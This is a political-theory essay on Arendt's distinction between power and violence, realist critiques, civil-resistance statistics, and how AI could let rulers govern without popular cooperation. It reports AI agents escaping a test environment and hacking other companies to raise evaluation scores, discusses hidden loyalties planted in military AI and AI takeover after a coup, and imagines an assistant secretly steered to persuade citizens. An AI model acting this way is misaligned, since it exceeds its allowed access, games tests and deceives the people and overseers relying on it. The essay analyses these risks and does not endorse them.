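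Menge's own example, public torture, shows that violence can also help create power through what it communicates. In *Discipline and Punish* (1975), Michel Foucault interpreted executions under the French monarchy as ceremonies that restored the king's authority after a crime had injured it. Menge combines this with an argument by the American critic Elaine Scarry. The torturers make the victim submit, or seem to submit, which turns their physical superiority into an appearance of power. If the spectators then go along with the display, they are acting in concert with those who staged it, and the apparent power becomes real.

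Jurgens's account of white mobs before the Civil War showed popular support and violence occurring together. Menge explains how violence might produce such support. He cites the historian Amy Louise Wood on lynchings in the early twentieth century, when photographs and films of them circulated widely in the United States. She argues that watching could give white spectators a sense of racial dominance. Watching violence does not always have this effect. Crowds at French executions sometimes pitied the condemned man or rioted, and campaigners later used pictures of violence against black Americans to argue for civil rights laws.

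This example is harder for Arendt to explain than Algeria. She held that violence is mute, but white viewers learned from the lynching photographs who belonged to the dominant group and what its members could do without punishment. She could still say that the viewers' response created the power, but she would have to accept that violence can communicate.

### How a few people can rule many

Popitz gives the example of a cruise ship in the Mediterranean with about a third as many deck chairs as passengers. At first, anyone who gets up leaves the chair free for someone else, and there are usually enough chairs. Then new passengers come aboard at a port, take the chairs and claim them as permanent property. They are in the minority, and the others resent them, but the new rule holds.

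Popitz argues that the owners succeed because they can organise much more easily than everyone else. Each gains immediately by recognising the others' claims, because one owner can guard another's chair while he has lunch. Passengers without chairs have no such simple bargain to offer one another. They would have to trust one another to get up and leave the chairs free if they went back to sharing, or agree who got the chairs if they seized them. So they protest one at a time, and each protester faces several owners. Later, the owners can let a few of the others use chairs in return for guarding them, which splits the majority further. Most passengers never have to think the arrangement fair, because it only requires the owners to accept one another's claims.

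Mann made a similar point about whole societies in the first volume of his history (1986). He says rulers have "organisationally outflanked" the masses. Most people comply because they have no organisation of their own and live inside organisations that others control. Even if they are discontented and know who is to blame, the people in one village don't know what those in the next will do, while the rulers hear from both and can send soldiers from one to the other.

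British India is a good example. Around 1900, about a thousand senior civil servants, most of them British, and some 70,000 British soldiers controlled a population of nearly 300 million. The British had come close to losing northern India in 1857, when most of the Bengal army rebelled and took Delhi. But the rebels in different towns had different leaders and aims, and most soldiers in the separate Madras and Bombay armies did not join them. The British could telegraph between regions, bring in troops from elsewhere and recruit new ones in the Punjab. After the revolt they raised the proportion of British soldiers, kept nearly all the artillery in British hands, and recruited Indian regiments from different groups to make them less likely to combine. In a later volume of *The Sources of Social Power*, Mann contrasts the countries that had mass parties with the colonies after 1890, where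 the masses "were only just beginning to stir".

The case supports Mann's argument only as it applies to the majority. British rule could continue without the agreement of most Indians, but it needed a great many Indian soldiers, policemen and clerks. The British army reforms show how well the British knew this. They kept relying on Indian soldiers but tried to make sure that the soldiers could not all refuse orders at once.

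The students whom Arendt called the "latent ally" of the minority at the disrupted lecture were in one room and could see one another. A farmer in Bengal who did nothing about British rule was hardly its ally in the same sense, because he could not find out whether millions of other farmers would act with him. Arendt's concept allows for this difference, since it makes power depend on the ability to act together, but Mann and Popitz explain where that ability comes from and how rulers prevent it.

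Mann and Arendt agree that people can do more together than alone. Mann took Parsons's term "collective power" for this, and called one party's power over another "distributive". Domhoff (2012), in *An Invitation to a Four-Network Theory of Power*, holds that collective power came first in human history and distributive power much later. Mann suggested how collective power might turn into distributive power. When people cooperate on a large task, such as an irrigation system, they divide the work, and some of them supervise it. Only the supervisors know what everyone is doing. If they begin to use this position for their own benefit, the others cannot refuse to work without giving up the water. Arendt described how the person who begins an action can become a ruler who merely gives commands, but she attributed this to a change in how people understood action, whereas Mann attributes it to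 how their work is organised.

### Ships, walls and written orders

Menge's second objection is about material things. In *The Human Condition*, Arendt calls action the only activity that goes on between people without "the intermediary of things or matter". She knew that citizens need food, houses and a place to meet, but she counted these as preconditions for power and did not think they affect how people then act together.

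Menge replies with an argument about baboons by the French sociologists Michel Callon and Bruno Latour. Baboons form alliances and hierarchies, but they have only their own bodies and signals to do it, so they have to keep working out who leads, who follows and who will let them pass. Humans can use objects to settle some of these questions. A uniform shows a stranger's rank, a written contract outlasts the conversation, and a wall keeps people out without anyone having to argue with them. Agreements can then extend to people who never meet and last without anyone renewing them.

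Menge's historical case is the Portuguese expansion that began in the fifteenth century, which he takes from the British sociologist John Law. A king in Lisbon who wanted something done in India had to send people who would be out of his sight for many months. Law argues that a combination of ships, instruments and training made this possible. The ships could carry cargo and guns over long distances. Navigators could find their latitude out of sight of land with instruments and tables, which they were trained to use in the same way on every ship. A crew could therefore reach a distant port, carry out written orders and report back. If any part of this had failed, an order from Lisbon would have had no effect in India.

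Arendt remarks that small groups can rule large empires. Menge points out that such a group would need robust infrastructure to control people so far away. The group's organisation partly consists of its ships, in the sense that its members could not communicate without them.

Mann's distinction between despotic and infrastructural power fits this case. A state has *despotic* power if its rulers can act without routinely negotiating with groups in society, and *infrastructural* power if it can carry out decisions throughout its territory. A Chinese emperor could order anyone's execution, but carrying out the order depended on finding the person. A modern democracy has much less despotic power but can tax almost everybody's wages. Hall and Schroeder's *An Anatomy of Power* summarises Mann's account, in which states mainly performed military functions until around the French Revolution and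 extended their infrastructural power later.

Arendt acknowledged in *On Revolution* that promises and compacts are not enough to make a political order permanent, and elsewhere she compared the law to a wall. Menge finds the comparison revealing because Arendt relies on the durability of an object without explaining how speech and action could produce anything so durable. In many modern societies, he adds, prisons and surveillance equipment help settle which interpretation of a law prevails.

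Power can also depend on material things without anybody using violence. Menge takes an example from Foucault, a classroom with an assigned desk for every pupil. The rows let a teacher see who is working, compare pupils and decide who may talk to whom. This arrangement affects what the pupils do and how they judge themselves, although nobody is hurting them and they have not agreed to it. Popitz went further and counted making things as a form of power, because whoever builds a road, a border wall or a factory sets conditions other people have to live under, often for generations.

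Menge may overstate how far Arendt separated power from things. She wrote that power is independent of material factors "to an astonishing degree", which is less than complete independence. Menge himself mentions the political theorist Xavier Marquez, who finds it implausibly restrictive to read her as saying that power can arise only where citizens appear to one another in speech and action. And Menge doesn't think things have power on their own. The wall in his example works only with guards and maintenance workers, just as the ships needed crews.

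His main point still holds despite these qualifications, and it helps to explain how officials can keep using power that citizens have stopped renewing. The officials have files, buildings and equipment designed for obedience to their orders. A new recruit who finds all this in place has to decide only whether to do his job, not whether to help found a state.

### What Bernstein and Ashcroft reply

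Bernstein agrees with the realists that power and violence usually occur together, and notes that Arendt said so too. He argues that this is why the sharp distinction matters, because people easily forget that acting together differs from coercion, and then fail to notice when people do act together. He quotes a 1952 letter in which Arendt told the philosopher Karl Jaspers that it is in the nature of thought to exaggerate. His example is the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Its supporters assumed that removing Saddam Hussein by force would start free political life there, but violence could only remove the dictator.

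This answers critics who think Arendt failed to notice the mixture, but not Menge, who accepts the distinction and asks how one part of the mixture affects the other.

According to Christopher Peys in *The Review of Politics*, Caroline Ashcroft goes further in *Violence and Power in the Thought of Hannah Arendt* (2021), arguing that violence can itself be political in Arendt's terms if it rests on power and serves a public end. She draws on Arendt's work well beyond *On Violence*, including 1940s articles calling for a Jewish army to fight Hitler. Arendt thought such an army would begin a Jewish politics, because Jews all over the world would have to demand it and volunteer for it together. Ashcroft also uses Arendt's writings on Rome and the American Revolution. She contrasts this public violence with "social violence", which Arendt regarded as antipolitical.

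Peys mentions Maša Mrovlje's objection that Ashcroft blurs the line between action and work, Arendt's term for making durable things. A carpenter knows what he wants to make and uses whatever tools are suitable. Arendt feared that people who conduct politics this way would treat one another as material, so a reading that lets violence serve a political goal may bring back what she wanted to exclude.

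Ashcroft's reading probably fits Arendt's writings as a whole better than the slogan that power and violence are opposites, and it easily covers Jo's anti-colonial group that decides with its supporters to fight. But most of her examples concern people who already have some power and then use violence, so they don't show whether violence can help produce power where there was none. Peys takes Arendt to allow violence that helps constitute the space for politics. If Peys is right, Arendt had already conceded much of what the realists want.

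### When only the rulers have power

Arendt answers the realists that the organised minority is itself acting in concert. She said this of slave-owners, and it is equally true of Popitz's chair-owners and the British in India. Arndt states the general principle that power over others always depends on a group's more basic ability to do things together. A small ruling class can dominate a scattered population because its members defend themselves and enforce their decrees jointly, and because the population cannot do the same.

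Arndt adds that this explains why tyrannies are often weak. A tyrant who keeps his subjects divided and afraid also prevents them from defending the country. Arndt's example is Athens, which was relatively weak under the tyrant Peisistratos and became the most powerful Greek city after the democratic reforms of Cleisthenes. One city is limited evidence, because much else changed in Athens during those decades. But the argument gives a ruler a reason not to rely on disorganising his subjects if he needs them for anything difficult.

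The reply succeeds against Mann and Popitz. Neither describes a ruler who manages without a group, and Mann even defines military power as the social *organisation* of violence. Menge likewise argues that a robber who succeeds because nobody happened to intervene has no real social power. The robber would have it only if other people backed him, tolerated him or were unlikely to challenge him.

But the reply is a major concession, because it means that power can belong entirely to the oppressors. Menge cites Breen's point that acting together usually involves particular groups with particular interests, and that the resulting power may be hierarchical and exclude people. A government that has power in Arendt's sense therefore has some group's support, but it may treat everyone else well or badly.

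The reply also risks becoming true whatever happens. Almost every lasting regime is supported by some group whose members cooperate, even if it is only a family and its bodyguards. If any such group is enough to support Arendt's claim that no government has rested exclusively on violence, the claim rules out very little, and there can be no counterexample as long as rulers need helpers. The claim becomes informative only if one asks how large the group has to be and what its members could refuse to do.

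It's also unclear who belongs to the group that holds power. Arendt's ruler depends on soldiers who are willing to use their weapons, but some of them may obey only because an officer will shoot them if they don't. If she counts them as acting in concert, frightened obedience can be power. If she doesn't, the group consists of the officers, and violence holds the rest of the army together. The second answer fits her definitions better, but it implies that a regime may have much less power than the number of people working for it suggests, and that violence can hold together people the regime needs.

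Some realists would agree with Arendt that such a regime lacks something. The British philosopher Bernard Williams, in *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005), held that politics starts with the need for order and safety. But he denied that one group terrorising another is in itself a political situation, and gave the Spartans' rule over the helots as an example. The Spartans had organised themselves, but Williams thought they still owed the helots a justification before their rule could count as a solution to disorder rather than part of it. Arendt's definition of power does not require a group to justify itself to people outside it.

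### Is the concept idealised?

Critics often call Arendt's concept idealised, and they may mean that it is false as a description, useless for explanation or openly normative.

If realist critics mean that Arendt's account of power is false as a description, the charge mostly fails. Arendt did not think that governments rule by discussion or that power and violence normally occur separately. Her definition applies to slave-owners and secret policemen as well as to revolutionaries. But two of her general claims go too far, because violence sometimes helps people to unite, as in Algeria, and the ability to act together over long distances depends heavily on material means.

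Menge considers the normative reading when he suggests that Arendt's distinction between power and violence may be *ameliorative*, meaning that it is chosen because it serves a good purpose, even if it departs from ordinary usage. People who think of violence as a kind of power will tend to see politics as a search for effective means, and violence is often effective in the short term. Keeping the two words apart might help prevent this view of politics. Bernstein likewise values Arendt's distinctions as critical standards for judging what we do.

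Arendt didn't present her distinctions as recommendations. Bernstein himself observes that she wrote as if any clear-thinking person would see five distinct phenomena. If the distinctions were recommendations, most of the realists' counterexamples would be irrelevant, since people who ignore a recommendation don't refute it. But her statement that even a tyrant needs supporters is a claim of fact, so counterexamples could refute it however useful it is. The robot-soldier passage makes sense only if she meant the statement this way, because she worried there that a fact about rulers might change.

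The normative charge is much more accurate about Arendt's idea of politics, in which equals persuade one another in public, than about her concept of power. Bernstein conflates the two when he writes that power grows as people treat each other as political equals. That may describe citizens in a town meeting, and perhaps slave-owners among themselves, but it hardly describes the police informers whom Arendt counted as part of a totalitarian ruler's power base.

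Only the charge about explanation holds, though "useless" is too harsh. Arendt's concept explains why a government with full arsenals can lose control once its soldiers stop obeying, which someone who only counts weapons would not expect. It does not explain why the passengers without deck chairs never join together, or how an order from Lisbon took effect in India. In *Political Violence and Race*, Kautzer (2019) makes the related complaint that Arendt, in writing about the United States, took the violence of the law and the state for granted and criticised mainly those who resisted it, especially the Black Power movement. Someone who assumes that state violence merely guards a political order from outside has little reason to ask whether that violence helped decide who could take part in the order.

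In *The paradox of political violence*, Ayyash finds politics and violence difficult to separate and thinks a harmonious account of the two is unlikely. One can repair much of Arendt's theory without such an account by keeping her definition of power and dropping the view that violence never helps a group to form and that material objects never affect how it acts. One can then say that the officers on a Portuguese ship had power because they acted together, that their guns coerced people in the ports, and that the ship let a few hundred men do this thousands of miles from anyone who would have helped them.

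## Do rulers still depend on many people's cooperation?

Arendt held that even a tyrant needs supporters, and the realists replied that a small, well-organised group may be enough. How large the group must be is a question of fact. If a government falls when its soldiers, clerks and workers stop cooperating, it depended on them, whichever definition of power one prefers. Political scientists have studied hundreds of attempts to bring governments down, many of them by withdrawing cooperation. Several writers on AI now argue that rulers may soon be able to govern without the people whose cooperation they used to need.

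### What happened in 323 campaigns

In 2006 Erica Chenoweth, an American political scientist finishing a doctorate on terrorism, attended a workshop on civil resistance, which means strikes, boycotts, demonstrations and other unarmed ways of opposing a government. According to Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025), Chenoweth read claims there that such methods could work better than armed revolt. Chenoweth suspected that the famous successes were outliers, and thought of Hungary in 1956 and Tiananmen Square as counterexamples. Maria Stephan, another participant, challenged Chenoweth to design a proper test, and the two carried it out together.

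Chenoweth and Stephan listed 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006. Each had at least 1,000 participants and aimed to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede. A campaign counted as a success if it reached its goal within a year of its peak. These rules excluded the American civil rights movement, which sought reform, and made Indian independence only a partial success because the British did not leave within a year of the campaign's peak. Chenoweth and Stephan also recorded each campaign's peak membership, the government's repression, any foreign support and whether security forces defected (International Center on Nonviolent Conflict, 2016).

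Chenoweth and Stephan (2008) reported in *Why Civil Resistance Works* that 53 per cent of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, against 26 per cent of the violent ones. Where governments cracked down, they found that nonviolent campaigns were six times as likely to succeed as violent ones. They think unarmed campaigns do better because they attract more people, and more kinds of people, which makes a government's own supporters more likely to change sides. When Serbs converged on Belgrade in 2000 to demand that President Slobodan Milošević resign, police ignored an order to fire. Some later explained that they thought they had seen a friend or a cousin in the crowd.

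Arendt built her case on this moment, when people with weapons stop obeying. But the study suggests that some people's cooperation matters far more than others'. Chenoweth's later work with Zoe Marks and Andrew Hocking indicates that a campaign with very few participants can set off a cascade of defections if it pressures the right members of the elite. And many governments have survived even when very large numbers of people turned against them. Campaigns in Bahrain and Brunei failed although 3.5 per cent of the population took part, a level at which Chenoweth had found that governments almost always gave way.

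### Selection and coding

The list may leave out more failed nonviolent movements than failed armed rebellions. If police break up an unarmed movement after its third meeting, few historians will hear of it. Failed armed rebellions probably leave more traces, because people record the deaths. If so, the study overstates how well nonviolent resistance works.

People may also join a campaign because they sense that the government is already weakening. The American political theorist Peter Levine contrasts this structural explanation, in which campaigns succeed because the regime has fractured, with Chenoweth and Stephan's view that campaigners' own choices predict success better. Chenoweth and Stephan took account of the type of regime, its military capacity and how much it repressed people, but those measures would not show that two generals had privately stopped trusting the president. This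 is a serious objection to the study as advice for campaigners. It is a much weaker objection to Arendt, because a regime that falls after losing its generals' support depended on that support, whatever caused the loss.

The coding also involves some difficult judgements. In Egypt in 2011, crowds fought the police and burned police stations, but researchers usually count the uprising as nonviolent because it had no armed wing. The army then withdrew its support from President Hosni Mubarak, let him fall and governed in his place. Under the one-year rule the campaign succeeded, although the army had abandoned only one man and kept control of the state. Coders also have to decide whether a government fell because of a campaign or merely during it.

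### Why campaigns now fail more often

Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, extended the list to 628 campaigns up to 2019. Of the 565 that had ended, 51 per cent of the nonviolent ones and 26 per cent of the violent ones had succeeded outright. These long-run averages had hardly changed, but recent campaigns had done much worse. The success rate of nonviolent campaigns reached 65 per cent in the 1990s. Since 2010 it has been below 34 per cent, and the rate for violent campaigns has been 8 per cent. The Ash Center's Nonviolent Action Lab, which Chenoweth directs, estimates that opponents have defeated about 90 per cent of mass movements for democracy since 2010. That estimate must use a different set of cases or a stricter definition of success.

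In 2020 Chenoweth mainly blamed the campaigns themselves for their declining success. Average peak participation had fallen from 2.7 per cent of the population in the 1990s to 1.3 per cent. Chenoweth granted that governments may also have learned to anticipate and suppress unarmed movements, for example by infiltrating them and provoking them into violence. Two other explanations, that regimes had become more entrenched and that the United States had stopped promoting democracy, had little historical support. Governments had become somewhat more willing to kill, at least on a small scale. According to Peace Science Digest, 92 per cent of nonviolent campaigns since 2007 faced some lethal violence, compared with 80 per cent between 1900 and 2006.

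By 2025 Chenoweth gave more weight to what rulers do. Fewer supporters of these regimes now defect, above all in the security forces. Governments have trained soldiers and police to resist appeals from a crowd, purged officers whose loyalty they doubted, and sometimes left the worst repression to outsiders. Saudi Arabia sent troops to Bahrain, and Russia sent troops to Kazakhstan.

None of this shows that rulers need fewer people. They would hardly purge and retrain their officers if they could do without obedience. But a Saudi soldier in Bahrain is unlikely to have relatives in the crowd. The king still needed people to cooperate with him, but they did not have to be Bahrainis, so his own subjects had lost some of their leverage over him even without AI. The British had used the same method in India when they recruited regiments from different groups.

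### Gradual disempowerment

Foreign troops can refuse orders too, and somebody has to pay them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that AI could weaken a state's dependence on people much more thoroughly, because it could replace them in nearly everything they do for the state. According to the paper, states have served their citizens tolerably well because they needed them. Citizens influence a state openly by voting, but also without trying, because it can't function unless they work, pay taxes and staff its offices. The paper suggests that this second influence may be more important, and that it is easy to overlook because no state has ever been without it.

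The argument considers three of the things that people provide to rulers, starting with money. A government funded by taxes on people's work has a reason to keep them educated and productive, and that reason weakens if most of its revenue comes from the profits of AI companies.

Governments also need police and soldiers, who limit what a government can do in two ways. A government can't badly mistreat the part of the population its forces come from, because they might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual officers may also refuse an order. Autonomous weapons would weaken both limits, and AI surveillance might let a government stop a protest before it grew.

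Finally, officials and judges use discretion, as when a clerk accepts a late form from someone who has been in hospital. Software that drafts and applies the rules could remove this discretion, and might make the law so complicated that people couldn't use it without more software.

Nobody has to plan this. A country that keeps people in these jobs may fall behind its rivals, and a machine that the government really controls doesn't take bribes or build a faction. People might even be pleased at first, because services improve, crime falls and elections continue. Kulveit and his co-authors do not assume that a ruler benefits in the end. Politicians who depend on AI advice they can't check may lose control along with everyone else. This would be closer to Arendt's "rule by Nobody" than to her man at the push button.

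As evidence, they point to *rentier states*, which are funded largely by oil or similar income and so depend less on their citizens. The analogy is useful, but people often overstate it. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) proposes a tax on AI use that governments would pass before they lose the incentive to help their citizens. It claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent heavily from their oil income on public jobs, health care and subsidies. A ruler who doesn't need his subjects' taxes may still pay for their goodwill. Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil and has kept them. Every rentier state also still needs soldiers and officials, so none of them can show what happens when a state needs no one's cooperation.

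### Seizing power with AI

Someone might also remove the need for cooperation deliberately and quickly. In August 1991 a group of senior Soviet officials, including the heads of the army and the KGB, tried to take over the government. They needed to capture the Russian parliament building, but officers of the KGB's elite unit would not storm it, and the coup collapsed within days. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) describe in *AI-Enabled Coups* how future plotters might use AI to avoid this problem.

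A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to him alone. Developers could hide a loyalty in an AI system, so that military robots running it pass every test but later obey the developers. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan, hack and design weapons until nobody could stop them. Proposed remedies include auditing AI systems for hidden loyalties, giving several institutions access to the best systems, buying military AI from more than one supplier, and having AI companies make and enforce rules against such uses. An AI system that refused to help with a coup would do some of what the KGB officers did in 1991.

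A comment on the report points out that the plotters would have to trust their AI systems and would have few people left to keep those systems under control. A human coup could therefore make it easy for the AI to take over in turn. Arendt's robot-soldier passage assumes obedient machines, and recent events give some reason to doubt that a ruler would have them. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI revealed in July 2026 that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies to try to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. The agents weren't trying to govern anybody, but OpenAI had not ordered the attack. A ruler who relied on such systems would still face disobedience, from machines instead of people.

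### Would people let it happen?

*Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, asks when humans were ever in control. It calls the disempowerment argument one of the smarter ones but expects ownership of AI to be widely spread, with plenty of checks and balances. An individual has always had almost no bargaining power against a society united against him, but this rarely matters because the others don't collude. The post sees no reason to think that AI systems in China and America would collude against humans either.

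Ownership matters, because if thousands of people and firms own capable machines, a ruler may still need many of them to cooperate. But Kulveit and his colleagues say explicitly that their argument doesn't require AI systems to coordinate. A government can also police its own streets without colluding with anyone in another country.

The forum post *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* also doubts how well institutions have served people so far. If institutions have served most people badly, Kulveit and his colleagues may overestimate how strongly current pressures correct them. People would then have less to lose, but also fewer means of defending themselves.

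Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises such scenarios for treating people as onlookers. He expects people who lose their jobs or their autonomy to organise, and others whose income depends on AI to organise against them. The conflict could begin before the technology is ready, because people react to what they expect. He calls such a break in social life a *social singularity*. He also doubts that the whole world would follow one path, since the European Union, China and the United States have very different institutions.

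Jedlička is right that the disempowerment paper says little about conflict, but his historical examples don't show that resistance succeeds. He cites the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and concedes that such revolts often had only a short-lived direct impact. The government sent about 12,000 soldiers against them and made machine-breaking a capital offence. His better example is the American film and television writers' strike of 2023, which won limits on how studios could use AI while they still needed the writers. Workers who wait until AI can write the scripts will have less to withhold, so Jedlička's reply depends on whether people organise early enough.

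Park and Tegmark (2023), in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, offer a reason why they may not. People whose work AI already does need help from people whose turn will come later, but the second group tends to wait and see. In their model, two movements fight a series of battles. One wants to restrict AI that replaces people and has split into *m* parts; the other wants to deploy it and has split into *n* parts. If the second movement is *s* times as strong overall, the first wins each battle with probability

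p = 1 / (1 + sm/n).

The first movement loses the whole conflict if it falls *m* battles behind, and wins if it gets *n* battles ahead. Suppose *s* is 2 and *n* is 10. If the weaker movement is united (*m* = 1), its chance of winning is about 80 per cent. With five parts the chance is 33 per cent, and with ten it is about 0.1 per cent, although the movement's total strength is the same.

The exact numbers mean little, because real conflicts aren't a row of separate battles and nobody can measure *s*. The model is useful for showing how much division could harm the weaker side, which Mann's idea of organisational outflanking also implies. Their main example is digital artists, many of whom dismissed the image generators of 2022 and had lost income to them a year later.

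The post *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* describes a related mistake in the debate. When someone worries that people will lose their economic influence, others reply that the state can regulate the economy. When someone worries about the state, others reply that culture will restrain it. Each reply is reasonable on its own, but relies on a part of society that AI may be changing at the same time.

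### How far replacement has gone

The war in Ukraine is the nearest thing to a test of automated combat. Both armies have used enormous numbers of drones, but human pilots have flown most of them, and neither side has been able to do without infantry. Both governments still needed more soldiers in 2024, when Ukraine lowered the minimum age for conscription from 27 to 25 and Russia raised its payments to volunteers and brought in North Korean troops.

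Governments want more autonomy in weapons and surveillance. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that the Pentagon designated the AI company Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let its technology be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The dispute shows that the Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions, but not that such weapons would have worked. Autonomous weapons would also shift the chance to refuse from the soldier, who can decline to fire at a particular crowd, to the supplier, which has to refuse in advance, when it signs the contract.

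Administration has been easier to automate, even without advanced AI. Between 2016 and 2019 the Australian government ran a scheme known as Robodebt. A computer averaged welfare recipients' yearly income from tax records into fortnightly amounts, compared these with what they had reported each fortnight, and sent repayment demands where the two differed. Staff had previously checked such cases by hand. Some objected to the new method, but the demands went out anyway. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme had been neither fair nor legal.

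Robodebt supports Kulveit and his colleagues on one point, because software took away the discretion of clerks who might have spotted the error. But the government gave up the averaging method after recipients challenged it in court. Lawyers and judges, whose work nobody had automated, could still refuse to cooperate.

Research matters for a different reason. The people who develop AI could be among the last whose cooperation a ruler needs. The break-ins of July 2026 show that AI agents can already do some skilled work that used to require a willing expert. OpenAI seems to expect much more. In a statement reproduced in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the company says AI may at some point speed up the development of new models so much that the world will need to slow it down.

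### What AI company employees can refuse

OpenAI made that statement in support of *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter by employees of AI companies, published on 28 July 2026. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on the first day, and Willison (2026) gives 1,324 a few days later. If workers' cooperation still gives them leverage anywhere, it should at these companies, which compete fiercely for a small number of researchers.

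The letter is a weak test, though, because the signatories didn't threaten to withhold anything. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary. Senior executives also signed, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and they have little need to pressure their own companies through an open letter.

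Their difficulty is with their competitors. Axios calls it a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party would do better if all held back but has a reason not to hold back alone. OpenAI did pause some of its training that July, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the security breach had forced it to. The letter came later, so it can't have caused that pause.

Employees had much more effect in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them, and within days Altman was back and most of the board had left. The company would have been worth little without its staff. The employees had power in Arendt's sense because they acted in concert, and this also gave them power over the board. But they used it to restore their boss, so the case doesn't show that they could have stopped him from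 doing something he wanted.

The dispute with the Pentagon is closer to that harder case. Nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter urging their companies to resist the military's pressure. TechRadar adds that both companies were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement that Anthropic had rejected. One supplier's refusal achieves little if another agrees. If AI takes over much of the research, employers will also need fewer of the people who sign such letters.

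### From 100,000 officers to 100 operators

A hypothetical ruler has 100,000 police officers and can stay in control as long as 70 per cent of them obey, so he falls only if more than 30,000 refuse. He then replaces them with machines directed by 100 operators. If he still needs 70 per cent to obey, he falls if more than 30 operators refuse.

Thirty-one people can meet in a kitchen and agree on a plan, but 30,001 officers in different towns could hardly agree on one without the ruler hearing of it. On numbers alone, the ruler seems to have made himself much more vulnerable by depending on fewer people.

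But he also has a fund of $1 billion for buying loyalty. It would pay 100,000 officers $10,000 each, which many people would give up rather than shoot at their neighbours. It would pay 100 operators $10 million each, enough to make them and their children rich. He can choose 100 people with great care, house them together and have someone read all their messages, but he could never know 100,000 officers so well. The operators may also work far from the crowd, where they won't recognise anyone in it.

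Small numbers also make the outcome less predictable. Suppose each person decides independently and has a 35 per cent chance of refusing. Among 100,000 officers, more than 30,000 will almost certainly refuse. Among 100 operators, the chance that 30 or fewer refuse is about one in six, so an unpopular ruler might survive by luck. If the chance of refusing is 25 per cent, the officers will almost certainly keep him in power, but the operators would bring him down about one time in ten. Real people watch what their colleagues do, which makes sudden mass refusals more likely than in this calculation.

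A rival with $2 billion could offer each operator twice what the ruler pays. In AD 193 the Praetorian Guard, the Roman emperors' bodyguard, murdered an emperor and sold the throne to the highest bidder. The operators also depend on technicians, power stations and suppliers of spare parts, so the number of people who could stop the machines is probably well above 100.

The 70 per cent threshold may also no longer apply if machines replace officers. An officer can police only a few streets, so the ruler needs most of his officers. With machines, the designers decide how many people are needed to control them. If one operator can direct all the machines, the ruler needs only that operator's loyalty. If he learns to direct them himself, he needs no operator and becomes Arendt's man at the push button. But if every order needs the approval of all 100 people, any one of them can stop him.

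## Can agreement shaped by AI count as power?

A ruler with capable machines could also use them to win people's support instead of doing without it. Suppose a president wants to postpone an election. Everyone in the country uses the same AI assistant, and his office has instructed it to argue, whenever politics comes up, that a vote this year would be dangerous. Most people come to believe this. Civil servants keep working for him after his term ends, and thousands of volunteers guard the ministries.

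Nobody has threatened these people, and they are acting in concert, so whether the president has power seems to depend on whether the source of their conviction matters.

### What Arendt, Habermas and Lukes would ask

The president has power by Arendt's definition, because she never required a group's convictions to be true or to originate with the group. But she also said that people form opinions only in open debate, so one could test the agreement by checking whether citizens discussed the postponement with one another, whether those who disagreed could say so, and whether everyone could get the facts. Conversations with the assistant wouldn't count, even if ten million people had them, because those people wouldn't have talked to one another. Very wide agreement would also be suspicious. In *On Revolution*, Arendt quoted Madison's remark that people who use their reason coolly and freely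 on a variety of questions inevitably come to differ on some of them.

If the citizens failed this test, Arendt would call their support a mood and probably expect it to be fragile. In *The Origins of Totalitarianism*, she observed that members of a totalitarian movement stop believing in its doctrine as soon as the movement collapses, even if they had been ready to die for it.

Habermas would look for structural violence. As with the tenants' rents, the test is to remove whatever keeps people from examining their belief and see whether they still hold it. Here that would mean publishing the instructions to the assistant, letting people hear the best case for holding the election, and giving them time to discuss it. In *The Theory of Communicative Action*, Habermas also described manipulation as a kind of concealed strategic action, in which one party pursues its own success but lets the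 other believe that both are trying to reach an understanding. The president's office does this to anyone who thinks the assistant is giving impartial advice.

Lukes would ask what the citizens would believe under conditions of relative autonomy and, in particular, without an assistant that the president controls. If they would think differently, the belief works against their interests, and the president's office could have acted otherwise, then the president has third-dimensional power over the volunteers who guard his ministries. Lukes's later account allows that the volunteers may still have power together.

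### How far chatbots can move people's opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments so far on political persuasion by AI, covering 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a chatbot that was instructed to argue for a particular position. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Chatbots instructed to concentrate on facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points compared with a control group, while those instructed only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3.

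Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than a point, and training mattered more. A small, freely available model did at least as well as a much larger commercial one when a second model picked the most persuasive of its possible replies. So neither a ruler nor his opponents would need the best AI to do this.

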